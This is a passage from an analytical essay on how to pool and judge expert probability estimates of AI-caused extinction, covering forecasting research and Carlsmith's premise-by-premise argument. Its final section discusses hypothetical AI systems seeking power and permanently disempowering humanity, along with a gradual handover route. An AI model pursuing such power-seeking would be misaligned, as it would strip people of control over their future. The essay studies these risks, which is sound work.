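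Real risks can have a similar structure, even though that example looks contrived. Suppose a dam will fail if and only if its gates are jammed and a record flood arrives. These events are independent and each has a 10% chance, so the prior probability of failure is 1%. An engineer finds that the gates are jammed and puts the chance of failure at 10%. A meteorologist learns that the flood is coming and also says 10%. Any average of their estimates is 10%, and combining them as if their evidence were independent given the outcome gives 55%. But the dam is certain to fail, and either expert could have worked that out if the other had added one sentence of explanation.

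Two experts can both raise their estimates even when their combined evidence should lower them. In a medical version of an example from Satopää and colleagues, half of all patients have a disease. Two doctors each run a different test, and the four possible pairs of results are equally common. The table shows two possible sets of disease rates.

| Test results | Disease rate, version A | Disease rate, version B |
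|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 40% | 100% |
| Only the first positive | 80% | 20% |
| Only the second positive | 80% | 20% |
| Both negative | 0% | 60% |

In either version, a doctor who knows only their own result should say 60% if it is positive and 40% if it is negative. Any given pair of forecasts is also as common in version A as in version B. But when both doctors say 60%, the right combined forecast is 40% in version A and 100% in version B. A hospital could find out which version it is in by following up patients for whom both doctors said 60%. Nobody can do that for human extinction, so the only way to find out how experts' evidence combines is to ask them about it.

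### What a pooling rule can guarantee

Neyman and Roughgarden study how well a rule for combining estimates performs when an adversary chooses how the experts' evidence is related. They measure how much the rule reduces expected squared error compared with reporting the prior, as a share of the reduction that someone who had seen all the evidence would achieve.

If the adversary is unrestricted, no rule can guarantee any improvement over the prior. The XOR case proves this, because someone who hears an estimate of 1/2 from each expert can do no better than the prior.

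A natural restriction is diminishing returns, meaning that each expert's evidence is worth less to someone who already has other experts' evidence. Under the simplest version of this condition, trusting one of two experts at random guarantees half of the possible gain, and no rule can guarantee more. In the worst case, each expert knows the answer half the time, and they are in the XOR case the other half. On average, the first expert's evidence brings half of the total gain and adding the second's brings the rest, so the condition holds. But a listener who hears only the numbers still learns nothing in the XOR case, and so gets only half of the gain.

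Averaging needs a stronger condition, which Neyman and Roughgarden call projective substitutes. Suppose one group of experts predicts what another group would conclude from its evidence. The condition requires that the prediction not get worse when a further expert shows their evidence to both groups. When this holds, averaging does better than trusting a random expert. Someone who also knows the prior can do better still by moving the average away from it.

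| Rule | Condition on the evidence | Guaranteed share, 2 experts | Guaranteed share, 7 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rule | None | 0% | 0% |
| Trust a random expert | Simple diminishing returns | 50% | 14% |
| Average | Projective substitutes | 71% | 25% |
| Average, moved away from a known prior | Projective substitutes | 76% | 31% |

These are the best possible guarantees for two experts. The shares fall as the number of experts grows, because someone who had seen seven people's evidence would know much more, and little of that evidence may be recoverable from their numbers. Neyman describes a case where this happens even though the listener knows exactly how the evidence overlaps. Each expert has a private piece of evidence, and all of them have one further piece in common. The quantity to forecast is the sum of all the pieces, with the common one counted once. Each expert reports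 the sum of their private piece and the common one, so the listener can't fully separate the two. The best possible rule for combining the reports achieves 89% of the gain available from the evidence itself when there are two experts, and about 4% when there are 100.

These guarantees are for estimates of quantities such as economic growth, and they don't carry over neatly to probabilities. For a large panel, the recommended adjustment multiplies the average's distance from the prior by about 1.73, so a prior of 50% and an average of 90% would give 119%. Squared error is also a poor measure for rare disasters, since it hardly distinguishes one in a hundred from one in ten billion. In 2024 Neyman listed a comparable guarantee for probabilities as an open question.

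The more basic difficulty is that a listener can't tell from the numbers whether the condition holds. The dam experts, for example, violate it, but if the engineer and the meteorologist both say 10%, the listener hears the same numbers that two people who had read the same report might give.

### Extremizing, and why rare risks are different

Extremizing means moving a pooled probability further from the prior. The Good Judgment Project's most accurate formula did something similar by pushing its combined figure towards 0 or 1. For probabilities, the usual method works on the odds:

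new odds = prior odds × (average odds / prior odds)^d

Here "average odds" is the geometric mean. An exponent d of 1 leaves the average unchanged, and a higher d moves it away from the prior. The coin examples show that the right d depends on how the experts' evidence is related. With a prior of 1/2 and two reports of 2/3, the average odds are 2 to 1. If both experts saw the same flip, d should be 1. If they saw different flips of the coin with unknown bias, d should be about 1.58, which gives odds of 3 to 1. In the basket example, d should be 2, which gives 4 to 1. No value of d helps in the XOR case, because the average equals the prior.

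Forecasters used to justify extremizing mainly by showing that it improved scores. Satopää and colleagues explain why it works. Averaging suits disagreement that comes from random error in measuring one true probability, but people also disagree because they have seen different parts of the evidence. Even if each person is calibrated given their own part, the average will be too close to 1/2 because it doesn't combine the parts.

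In their model, the evidence consists of many small pieces for and against the event, and the event happens if the total is positive. Suppose the prior is 1/2, each of two forecasters has seen a quarter of the evidence, and both say 80%. If they saw the same quarter, the right combined estimate is 80%. If their quarters overlap by half, it is about 88%. If they saw entirely different quarters, it is about 98%.

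Neyman reports that an exponent of about 2 has worked well on real forecasts. But the formula also needs a prior, and for rare risks the choice of prior greatly affects the result. The next table applies a modest exponent of 1.5 to a pooled estimate of 3%, the AI experts' median for extinction in the 2022 tournament.

| Prior | 3% becomes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 1.6% |
| 3% | 3% |
| 1% | 5% |
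| 0.1% | 15% |

Pushing a number towards 0 or 1 amounts to assuming a prior of 50%. Experts who started at 50% and now say 3% have seen strong evidence against extinction, so pooling their evidence should lower the figure. If they started at 0.1%, they have seen strong evidence for extinction, and pooling should raise the figure. The two results differ by a factor of 27. A prior of 50% is hard to defend for human extinction, but nobody knows which lower prior to use, and the experts may not have started from the same one.

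The exponent is uncertain too. If the experts all relied on the same published arguments, it should be close to 1, in which case the prior hardly matters. Extremizing also assumes that each forecaster is calibrated. If they all started at 0.1% and say 3% only because it sounds cautious, moving the figure to 15% makes a shared error five times as large. To choose sensibly, one would need to know where the experts started and what they have seen since.

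### Can people reach the right answer by exchanging numbers?

Experts could also tell each other their probabilities and revise them, instead of having someone else pool them. Neyman recounts the best-known result about this, Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem on when people cannot "agree to disagree". Suppose two people reason perfectly and start from the same prior but have different evidence. If their current probabilities are common knowledge (each knows the other's, knows that the other knows, and so on), those probabilities must be equal.

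They can reach that point by taking turns to state a number. Suppose someone draws a ball from a set numbered 1 to 9, and the question is how likely it is to be either 3 or 4. Ann learns only whether the ball is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Ben learns only whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8, or is 9. The ball is number 1.

Ann says 1/3, so Ben can rule out 7, 8 and 9, for which she would have said zero. Ben says 1/2, which rules out 5 and 6, for which he would have said zero. If Ann's group were 4–6, she would now know that the ball was 4 and would change her answer. She says 1/3 again, so Ben concludes that her group is 1–3 and changes his answer to 1/3. He learned something new from her second answer even though it was the same as her first. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson later showed that how much two people need to communicate to get close to agreement depends on how close they want to be, not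 on how much they know.

Ann and Ben reach the answer that their combined evidence supports, but that isn't guaranteed. In the XOR case, both experts say 1/2 at the start, so they already agree and would learn nothing by repeating the number. If each shared their bit, they would know the answer. In 1982, John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis drew this distinction between agreeing and revealing all the evidence.

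They also proved that failures like XOR are exceptions, and that for almost every way of distributing evidence, a single exchange of numbers reveals all of it. If each bit were 1 with probability 50.1% instead of 50%, an expert holding a 0 would say 50.1% and one holding a 1 would say 49.9%, so each could infer the other's bit. But this requires exact numbers and a listener who knows precisely which evidence would produce each number, and neither condition holds when someone says "about 10%".

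Agreement is more meaningful when the experts' evidence has diminishing returns. Neyman and two colleagues proved that under a suitable version of that condition, two people who nearly agree must also be close to the answer they would reach by sharing all their evidence. Roughly, the condition rules out evidence like the two bits, which is worth little separately and a lot together. So if one person learns almost nothing new from the other's number, they would also learn almost nothing new from the evidence behind it. But if their combined evidence is misleading, they will agree on something false.

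The sceptics and the concerned group knew each other's views and still ended at 0.12% and 20%. Aumann's theorem implies that they did not meet its conditions. They may have started from different priors, doubted each other's reasoning, or failed to reason as the theorem assumes. This doesn't mean they should have settled on a number in between.

### Asking people what others will say

Unexplained answers can be more informative if each expert also predicts how others will answer. Neyman describes a method that does this, called Bayesian truth serum, which the economist Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004 for questions whose outcome nobody will learn in time. It rewards experts for predicting others' answers accurately and for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted. The tournament's reciprocal scoring rewarded only accurate predictions of others' answers.

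The added reward gives people a reason to be honest. Someone who holds a view can treat their own opinion as evidence that the view is common. People who don't hold it lack that evidence, so they tend to underestimate how common it is. Prelec showed that if everyone else answers truthfully, an expert who reasons this way does best by answering truthfully too.

The same comparison can show when a minority knows something the majority doesn't. Suppose 60% of a group believe a false rumour, and 40% have checked it and found it false. The believers don't know that anyone has checked, and expect only 10% of the group to reject the rumour. Those who checked know that most people haven't, and expect 35% to reject it. The average prediction is 20%, but 40% reject it. That is twice as many as predicted, which is a reason to take the minority seriously even though nobody has explained their answer.

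This method depends on people predicting one another's estimates sensibly, and it can't help if nobody in the group has checked. In the 2022 tournament, the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. Mistakes like that would make high estimates look surprisingly rare, which would count against them whether or not they were right.

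## Do reasons make estimates more accurate, or only more convincing?

One sentence of explanation would have been enough in the dam example, but that example is too artificial to show how often reasons help in practice. Writing reasons might make a forecaster more careful, and reading them might make a listener more accurate. Even if they do neither, reasons might show which forecasters are worth listening to. The evidence is strongest for the idea that reasons reveal a forecaster's skill, and weakest for the idea that requiring reasons improves that skill.

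### Rewarding forecasters for their reasons

In the last season of its tournament, from August 2014 to June 2015, the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned about 1,850 people to be scored on accuracy, on how they worked ("process"), or on both equally. Half of the process score came from habits that had accompanied accuracy in earlier seasons, such as revising forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from fellow forecasters, who rated how useful the written reasons were without seeing the probability. Everyone took the same 90-minute training course.

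The forecasters who were accountable only for their process did slightly worse than the others. The researchers averaged each group's forecasts on 135 questions and graded them with a Brier score from 0 (perfect) to 2. The accuracy group scored 0.28, the mixed group 0.30 and the process group 0.33. The gap between the accuracy and process groups was about a quarter of a standard deviation, and it grew over the season. The difference was smaller among individual forecasters, and on one of two measures it could have been due to chance.

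*Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) reports that trained team members who were held accountable for their process that season averaged 73 words per explanation, compared with 54 for those under the ordinary rules. The process group scored 0.18 standard deviations above the average forecaster, and the other group scored 0.21 above.

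This suggests that rewarding people for following good practice is a poor substitute for telling them when they were wrong. It doesn't show that thinking about reasons is useless, since all the groups could write them down. Nobody will learn the outcome of an extinction forecast in time to correct the forecaster, but rewarding good practice may still be better than nothing. A comparison group with no accountability scored 0.41, although its members came from a different pool and had no training.

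The people who rated the explanations could then revise their own forecasts, so the experiment also measured how convincing the explanations were. Readers revised their forecasts after 10.6% of the explanations from the process group, 9.9% from the mixed group and 8.2% from the accuracy group. These revisions made them more accurate 85% of the time, regardless of which group had written the explanation. So rewarding people for their reasons made those reasons more persuasive, but it didn't make the resulting revisions more likely to improve accuracy.

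### Reading other people's reasons

Some of that gain may have come simply from thinking again. *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting* (1996), by Gene Rowe and George Wright, reports an experiment that imitated a Delphi study. People forecast economic and political events and could later revise their forecasts, and the kind of feedback they got between rounds varied across three conditions. Accuracy improved in all three, including one with no feedback.

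Reasons seem to change how people revise their estimates. According to *the delphi technique as forecasting* (2014), a blog summary of Delphi research, participants who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often than others but became more accurate when they did. Participants who saw only the group's numbers, or just answered again, did not become more accurate when they changed theirs. The summary also mentions an experiment in which people who saw the group's median and range did better if they saw reasons too. Reasons help people judge whether someone who disagrees with them knows something, which a number alone doesn't show.

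Rowe and Wright's later review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, found that Delphi groups beat a statistical combination of separate judgements in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. This is weak evidence for exchanging reasons, although it is often taken as support. The tally doesn't show how large the wins were, and the studies differed in whether panellists saw any reasons.

An experiment at the RAND Corporation, which developed Delphi, suggests that a reason is useful when it adds a relevant fact. For *The Delphi Method, IV*, Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) asked groups 20 general-knowledge questions and let them revise their answers. Showing people more detail about how the group's answers were distributed did not improve accuracy. Giving them a relevant fact did, and it also led them to change more answers. A written reason can supply such a fact or only restate an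 opinion at greater length.

In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (2023), Bolger, Rowe and colleagues found that reasons had very little effect on people's answers. They asked 252 people, recruited online, ten yes-or-no questions about the near future. After answering, each participant saw between 6 and 18 other answers with reasons, two thirds of which always contradicted the participant's own answer. On nine of the ten questions, between 20% and 50% of participants started with the wrong answer, so many could have improved. But at most slightly more than one in ten answers changed, and changes for the worse roughly balanced changes for the better. Giving three different reasons for each side was no more persuasive overall than repeating one.

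Bolger and colleagues had no group that saw answers without reasons, so their result can't show whether seeing reasons was better or worse than seeing answers alone. The reasons came from 30 people who were recruited in the same way as the participants and probably knew few facts that the participants didn't. Experts might have more to tell one another, though months of written argument about AI risk changed few forecasts in the 2022 tournament. Overall, the experiments suggest that reasons help modestly when they contain new information, and little or not at all otherwise.

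### Judging forecasters by their explanations

Readers can learn something about a forecaster from the reasons they give, even if those reasons change nobody's mind. Forecasters in a 2019 tournament predicted whether North Korea would launch a medium- or longer-range missile that summer. One wrote about Kim Jong Un's behaviour when he feels ignored, and another noted that the last known launch was in 2017. Karvetski and colleagues expected forecasters who look for a reference class, as the second did, to be more accurate on the whole, and trained software to recognise them by their vocabulary.

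They also measured how much forecasters weighed competing considerations ("dialectical complexity", marked by more "howevers") and how much they added points on the same side ("elaborative complexity", marked by more "moreovers"). Among 485 people recruited online for the 2019 tournament, accuracy correlated at 0.20 with the "however" style, 0.18 with using reference classes and only 0.11 with the "moreover" style. In the Good Judgment Project's data, the correlations were 0.28 for the "however" style and 0.32 for reference classes. Forecasters' own reports of whether they had used a reference class were a much worse guide to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.15.

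In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score 55,463 explanations from the Good Judgment Project on their meaning as well as their vocabulary. The model scored each explanation for 60 patterns, such as statistical reasoning, oversimplification and reliance on gut feeling. The combined measure of quality had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast and 0.51 with a forecaster's accuracy over a season. It accounts for about 4% of the variation in accuracy between forecasts and 26% of the variation between forecasters. Luck affects any single outcome, so even a perfect measure of reasoning would correlate fairly weakly with the accuracy of single forecasts.

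The measure was much better at finding bad forecasts than excellent ones. Forecasts with explanations in the lowest ninth did much worse than the crowd. Accuracy improved quickly up to about the bottom third of explanations, then hardly rose. Forecasters' accuracy also correlated more strongly with their record in the previous season (0.70) than with their explanations (0.55). So a listener who doesn't know a forecaster's track record can use an explanation to rule out careless forecasters, but shouldn't expect it to identify the best.

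Human readers were worse than the software at judging a forecast's accuracy from its explanation. Trained forecasters rated 5,190 explanations, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.07 with forecast accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the software. The raters favoured long explanations (ratings and length had a correlation of 0.62), although length was almost unrelated to the accuracy of individual forecasts. In a separate, more recent set of forecasts, human ratings did about as well as the software on individual forecasts but were still much worse at identifying accurate forecasters.

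These measures probably would not work on extinction forecasts. The researchers fitted them to geopolitical questions that usually resolved within about a year. Many of those questions had a usable base rate, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and forecasters who look up such a figure do well partly because it is available.

The software would probably have rated the sceptics' explanations in the 2023 collaboration above the concerned group's more theoretical ones, because it learned to give lower ratings to forecasters who reason only from the details of the case. Those ratings would be right if AI resembles past technologies, but the two groups disagree about whether it does.

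Mechanistic arguments are also too common to distinguish one forecaster from another. Karvetski and colleagues found causal reasoning in 77% of the explanations and statistical reasoning in only 19%.

### Detail makes a story seem likelier

In July 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul about the coming year. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

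The combined event can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because every future that contains both events also contains the suspension. But the invasion gives the suspension a cause, and a suspension is hard to imagine without a stated reason. Tversky and Kahneman, who published the experiment in 1983, called this error the conjunction fallacy. AI researchers seem to have made the same mistake in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, where their median estimate was higher when the question named loss of control as the cause.

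Replacing experts' numbers with threat models can mislead readers, because each step added to a threat model makes that exact sequence less likely but can make the outcome seem more likely. Asking for counts instead of percentages can make this kind of error less common. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, about 65% of respondents gave the narrower group the higher figure. Only about 25% did so when asked how many out of 100 men belonged to each group. Asking how many of 100 similar worlds would go through every step of a threat model might help in the same way, although nobody has experience of such worlds to draw on.

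Splitting an event into parts has a related effect. Tversky and Derek Koehler explained it in 1994 with support theory, in which people judge descriptions of events instead of the events themselves. A description has "support", which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind when someone reads it. The judged probability of A rather than B is

support for A / (support for A + support for B).

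People usually judge an event more likely when its description is broken into parts, because each part brings to mind evidence that the general description did not. Tversky and Koehler asked students about the cause of a randomly chosen death in the United States. The students gave natural causes a 58% probability. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53%.

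Natural causes account for about 92% of deaths, so unpacking them brought the students' estimates closer to the truth, while unpacking unnatural causes moved their estimates further away. Unpacking can therefore correct an estimate that was too low because people forgot some possibilities, or push one that was already too high even higher.

Specialist knowledge does not prevent this. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock describes asking experts to work through detailed scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada, where Quebec might have seceded. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to a set of outcomes, exactly one of which had to happen, added up to more than 100%. The effect was larger among the flexible thinkers Tetlock calls foxes, who were usually better forecasters. Foxes could imagine how almost any scenario might happen, so they gave too much probability to too many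 of them.

### Listing the ways a catastrophe is averted

Writers who warn about AI usually break catastrophe down into specific scenarios, such as loss of control, engineered pandemics and attacks on infrastructure, but leave "none of this happens" as a single item. There are also many ways a catastrophe might not happen. Training methods might work well enough, a smaller accident might lead governments to impose controls, progress might stall, or weaker AI systems might catch the dangerous ones. Support theory predicts that reading this second list would lower a reader's estimate of the risk.

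Suppose a reader starts with 1 unit of support for catastrophe and 9 for safety, and unpacking either description doubles its support.

| What the reader sees in detail | Support for catastrophe | Support for safety | Judged probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Ways it could happen | 2 | 9 | 18% |
| Ways it could be averted | 1 | 18 | 5% |
| Both | 2 | 18 | 10% |

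The reader's estimate ranges from 5% to 18% without any new evidence about AI. It returns to 10% in the last row only because the example doubles both sides. With real lists, one may contain more possibilities the reader had forgotten than the other, and then the estimate should change. Seeing both lists at least keeps the estimate from depending only on which side was described.

These effects are probably too small to explain the whole dispute about AI. Unpacking raised the students' estimates by a factor of 1.3 for natural causes and 1.7 for unnatural ones, and mentioning an invasion of Poland raised the forecasters' estimates by a factor of 3.4. The two sides' estimates in the 2023 collaboration differed by a factor of more than 100. The effect might be larger for rare events, since the forecasters in Istanbul were judging probabilities below 1%, but one experiment is weak evidence.

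### How far people move towards someone else's number

Stories can persuade people too easily, but a number without a story usually persuades them too little. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger studied this in experiments published in 2000. Participants estimated the dates of historical events, saw another person's estimate and then gave a final answer. Suppose someone guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1850, sees an estimate of 1880 and settles on 1859. They have moved 9 of the 30 years, so they have given the advice a weight of 30%. (The canal opened in 1869.)

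In experiments like this, people typically give advice a weight of about 20% to 40%. A 2022 meta-analysis by Phoebe Bailey and colleagues, with more than 17,000 participants, found an average of 39%. The weight varies a good deal, with many people ignoring a piece of advice entirely and others moving halfway toward it or adopting it.

The best weight depends on how accurate the adviser is. Suppose the listener and the adviser make unrelated errors of the same typical size. Giving the advice a weight of *w* multiplies the listener's expected squared error by (1 − *w*)² + *w*². The best weight is 50%, which halves the expected squared error. A weight of 30% cuts it by 42%, which is 84% of the possible improvement.

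Underweighting advice loses far more accuracy when the adviser is better. If the adviser's typical error is half the listener's, the best weight is 80%, which cuts the listener's squared error to 0.20 of its original size. A listener who sticks to 30% cuts it only to 0.51. People adjust for an adviser's quality when they can see it. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that participants who learned the right answers gave less weight to poor advisers, and that advisers lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one. Someone who hears an expert's p(doom) doesn't learn the right answer, so they can't judge the expert's quality this way.

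Yaniv and Kleinberger argue that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's, so their own seems better supported. In the experiment by Bolger and colleagues, participants saw many contrary reasons and still kept about nine answers in ten, which suggests that not knowing the adviser's reasons is only part of the explanation. Bolger and colleagues suspect that participants interpreted the reasons to favour the answer they already had. The questions also allowed only yes or no, so participants could not partly revise their answers.

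The usual weights don't carry over easily to small probabilities. Someone who estimates a risk at 1%, hears an estimate of 20%, and moves 30% of the way toward it ends at 6.7%. If they move 30% of the way in log odds, they end at 2.6%. Dates have an obvious scale for measuring distance, but for rare risks the choice of scale matters more than whether the weight is 30% or 39%. Calculating the best weight also involves assuming that the two people's errors are unrelated, which is doubtful for AI risk.

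Almost all this research uses general-knowledge questions or events less than a year away. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) graded forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, which is closer to the time scale of the AI debate. They found that specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons. That is a reason not to dismiss specialists' long-range numbers altogether, but the study compared groups of people, not good and bad explanations. The 2022 tournament could provide a better test when more of its questions resolve in 2030, because researchers can then check whether the people who explained their forecasts well were also more accurate.

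## How far can a mechanistic argument be relied on?

The explanations in forecasting tournaments were usually a few dozen words long. A threat model can be far more explicit. The best-known attempt to give every step of a threat model its own probability is probably Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, examined one route to disaster, in which people build AI systems that permanently take power away from humanity.

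Carlsmith's argument has six premises about what happens by 2070. They concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain by having power over people. The probability of each premise assumes that all the earlier ones are true. The right-hand column shows what happens if each probability moves halfway to certainty.

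| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Halfway to certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 82.5% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 70% |
| 4. Some of them, once in use, seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 82.5% |
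| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 70% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation | 95% | 97.5% |
| Product | 5% | 29% |

Carlsmith gives reasons for each figure. Premise 4 might fail, for example, because smaller accidents would come first and people would respond to them. He gives premise 5 only 40% because $1 trillion of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far less than humanity losing control of the world.

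The changes in the right-hand column look modest individually, but together they raise the risk almost sixfold. Halving the probability of every premise instead would cut the risk to 0.08%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values that seemed defensible, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

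In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives only the new total, so readers can't see which premises' probabilities he had changed or dispute the new figure line by line, as they can with the 5%.

### What the reviewers disagreed about

Setting out the argument clearly did not bring the report's twelve reviewers to agree on the risk. Most of them gave their own probabilities for the same premises, and their overall estimates ran from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The middle two estimates were 2% and 3.5%.

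The premise-by-premise estimates show where Carlsmith and Leopold Aschenbrenner disagreed. Aschenbrenner's overall risk estimate was 0.5%, a tenth of Carlsmith's. They gave identical figures for premises 2, 3 and 4, so the whole gap comes from their estimates of when the systems will be possible, whether the damage would spread to all of humanity, and how bad that would be.

The breakdown is even more useful when two totals agree. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous reviewer both put the risk at 2%, and a listener who heard only those totals would think they held the same view.

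| Premise | Wallace | Anonymous reviewer | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems possible | 10% | 90% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder | 30% | 80% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 95% | 10% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 75% | 90% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | No answer | 70% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 2% | 2% | 1% |

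Wallace and the anonymous reviewer both put the risk at 2%, for different reasons. Wallace doubted that anyone would build such systems by 2070, but thought they would be quite dangerous if built. The anonymous reviewer expected them to be built, but thought people would correct the problems before they did great damage. If both learned that the systems had arrived, and kept their other estimates the same, Wallace's figures would imply a 17% chance that humanity loses power, while the anonymous reviewer's estimate of catastrophe would rise only to 2.5%. A reader given only the two 2% estimates could not have worked out this difference.

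The superforecasters' figures are the May 2023 medians from a panel that the company Good Judgment assembled. The panel was more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Its probabilities for them multiply to 42%, and his to 21%. For the last three, its probabilities multiply to 0.5%, and his to 25%. So most of the disagreement is about what happens after people have built dangerous systems. Part of it is about whether a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe. That depends partly on how good a future run by AI systems could be, which is not a forecasting question, and forecasting elections well doesn't show that someone can judge it well.

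The panel's six medians also multiply to 0.2%, although its median for the whole sequence was 1%. Multiplying medians may account for part of that gap, as it may in the LEAP survey. But one reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave the premises probabilities that multiply to 44%, and his overall estimate was 65%. He worried that multiplying the probabilities of many steps gives too low an answer.

### Do long chains give answers that are too low?

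This worry is usually called the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with Nate Silver's six-stage forecast for Donald Trump, which gave Trump even odds at each stage. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's odds implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put the chance at 75%. Silver knew that each probability should assume success at the earlier stages, but people who merely imagine a surprising success don't revise their views as far as they would if they saw it happen.

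Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's premises can understate the chance that they are all true when the premises depend on the same underlying fact. Suppose controlling the aims of AI systems is equally likely to turn out hard or easy. Two otherwise independent premises are each 90% likely if it is hard and 10% likely if it is easy, so each is 50% likely overall. Multiplying 50% by 50% gives 25%, but the chance that both are true is 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1², or 41%. To get 41% by multiplication, a forecaster would have to use 82% for the second premise, which is its probability if the first is true.

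People also avoid extreme probabilities. The dialogue *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, between a pessimist and an optimist about AI, gives the example of a claim that is 90% likely to be true and is split into 24 steps. Each step must then be about 99.6% likely. Someone who thinks 95% is confident enough for each step will put the whole claim at 29%. The optimist uses this against the pessimist, who has argued that two dozen things will change once AI systems become stronger than people and that nobody could get them all right at the first attempt. Forecasters who break survival into many steps can make it look unlikely in the same way.

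Carlsmith responded to the objection by rewriting his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak reassurance, because he chose the figures to be consistent with the longer version and says he had grown used to thinking in six steps. Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gives the same three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to the 77%. Soares thought this was probably still too low, partly because the argument was still split into stages. But three steps leave little room for that kind of bias, and most of the difference between 5% and 77% comes from disagreement about how hard it is to make powerful AI safe.

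Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, so the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's advice never to reason in stages, quoted on Arbital, goes too far. An event that requires several things to happen doesn't become likelier because somebody describes it in one sentence. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc discusses an argument for doom with just two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that they will then destroy humanity. Anyone who estimates the second premise has to combine Carlsmith's last few steps in their head, where nobody else can check the result.

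*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) defends staged estimates after Yudkowsky called one of Kaufman's own an egregious example of the fallacy. Kaufman had estimated the chance that freezing his body after death would lead to his revival. He made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and decided in advance how high the answer must be for him to sign up. He also points out that businesses routinely estimate what share of customers will get through each step towards a purchase, and do much better that way than by guessing the total. This is good evidence for staged estimates where people can count customers at each step, but much weaker evidence where nobody has ever observed the steps.

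A chain of premises can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, describe a takeover in which no AI system has to seize anything. Companies hand over their decisions to AI because human judgement is slow and their competitors have already stopped using it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity? (2026)* allows for other routes by adding the probability of existential outcomes that follow a specified AI catastrophe to the probability of those that occur without one, such as a gradual loss of human power. Carlsmith calls his 5% a lower bound for this reason, and would add perhaps one or two percentage points for power-seeking scenarios that violate one of his premises.

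Adding routes creates the opposite bias. If ten separate routes each have a 1% chance, and a forecaster gives each one 3% because 3% sounds small, the estimated total is 30% instead of 10%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that people seldom add up the probabilities openly. They say there are many ways for things to go wrong and leave the listener to overestimate the total.

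An assumption that several premises share can make the estimated product too high or too low. In the example of hard and easy control, ignoring what the premises had in common made the answer too low. But premises 3 to 5 of Carlsmith's argument also share the assumption that very different goals would give an AI system reasons to seek power. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to recent mathematical results meant to support this assumption. Carlsmith himself, replying to Soares, gives some probability to the idea that picturing AI systems as rational agents at all is a mistake. Suppose the assumption is only 60% likely to be true, and this route to disaster requires it. Someone who estimates all three premises as if the assumption were certain will get a product that is two thirds too high.

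So there is no standard correction for a long chain of steps. But a forecaster can estimate the outcome both directly and step by step, as Kokotajlo did, and look for the reason if the two estimates differ.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Some mechanistic arguments conclude that a disaster is almost impossible. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an argument gives only the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. The probability that a reader needs is

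P(X) = P(X given the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(X given it is flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, and the report looks so solid that a reader gives it only a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. Suppose the reader also thinks that, if the report is flawed, the chance of the catastrophe is one in 1,000. The chance that the report is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, while the chance that the report is sound and the catastrophe happens is about one in a billion. The reader should therefore put the total risk at about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, with almost all of it coming from the possibility that the report is flawed.

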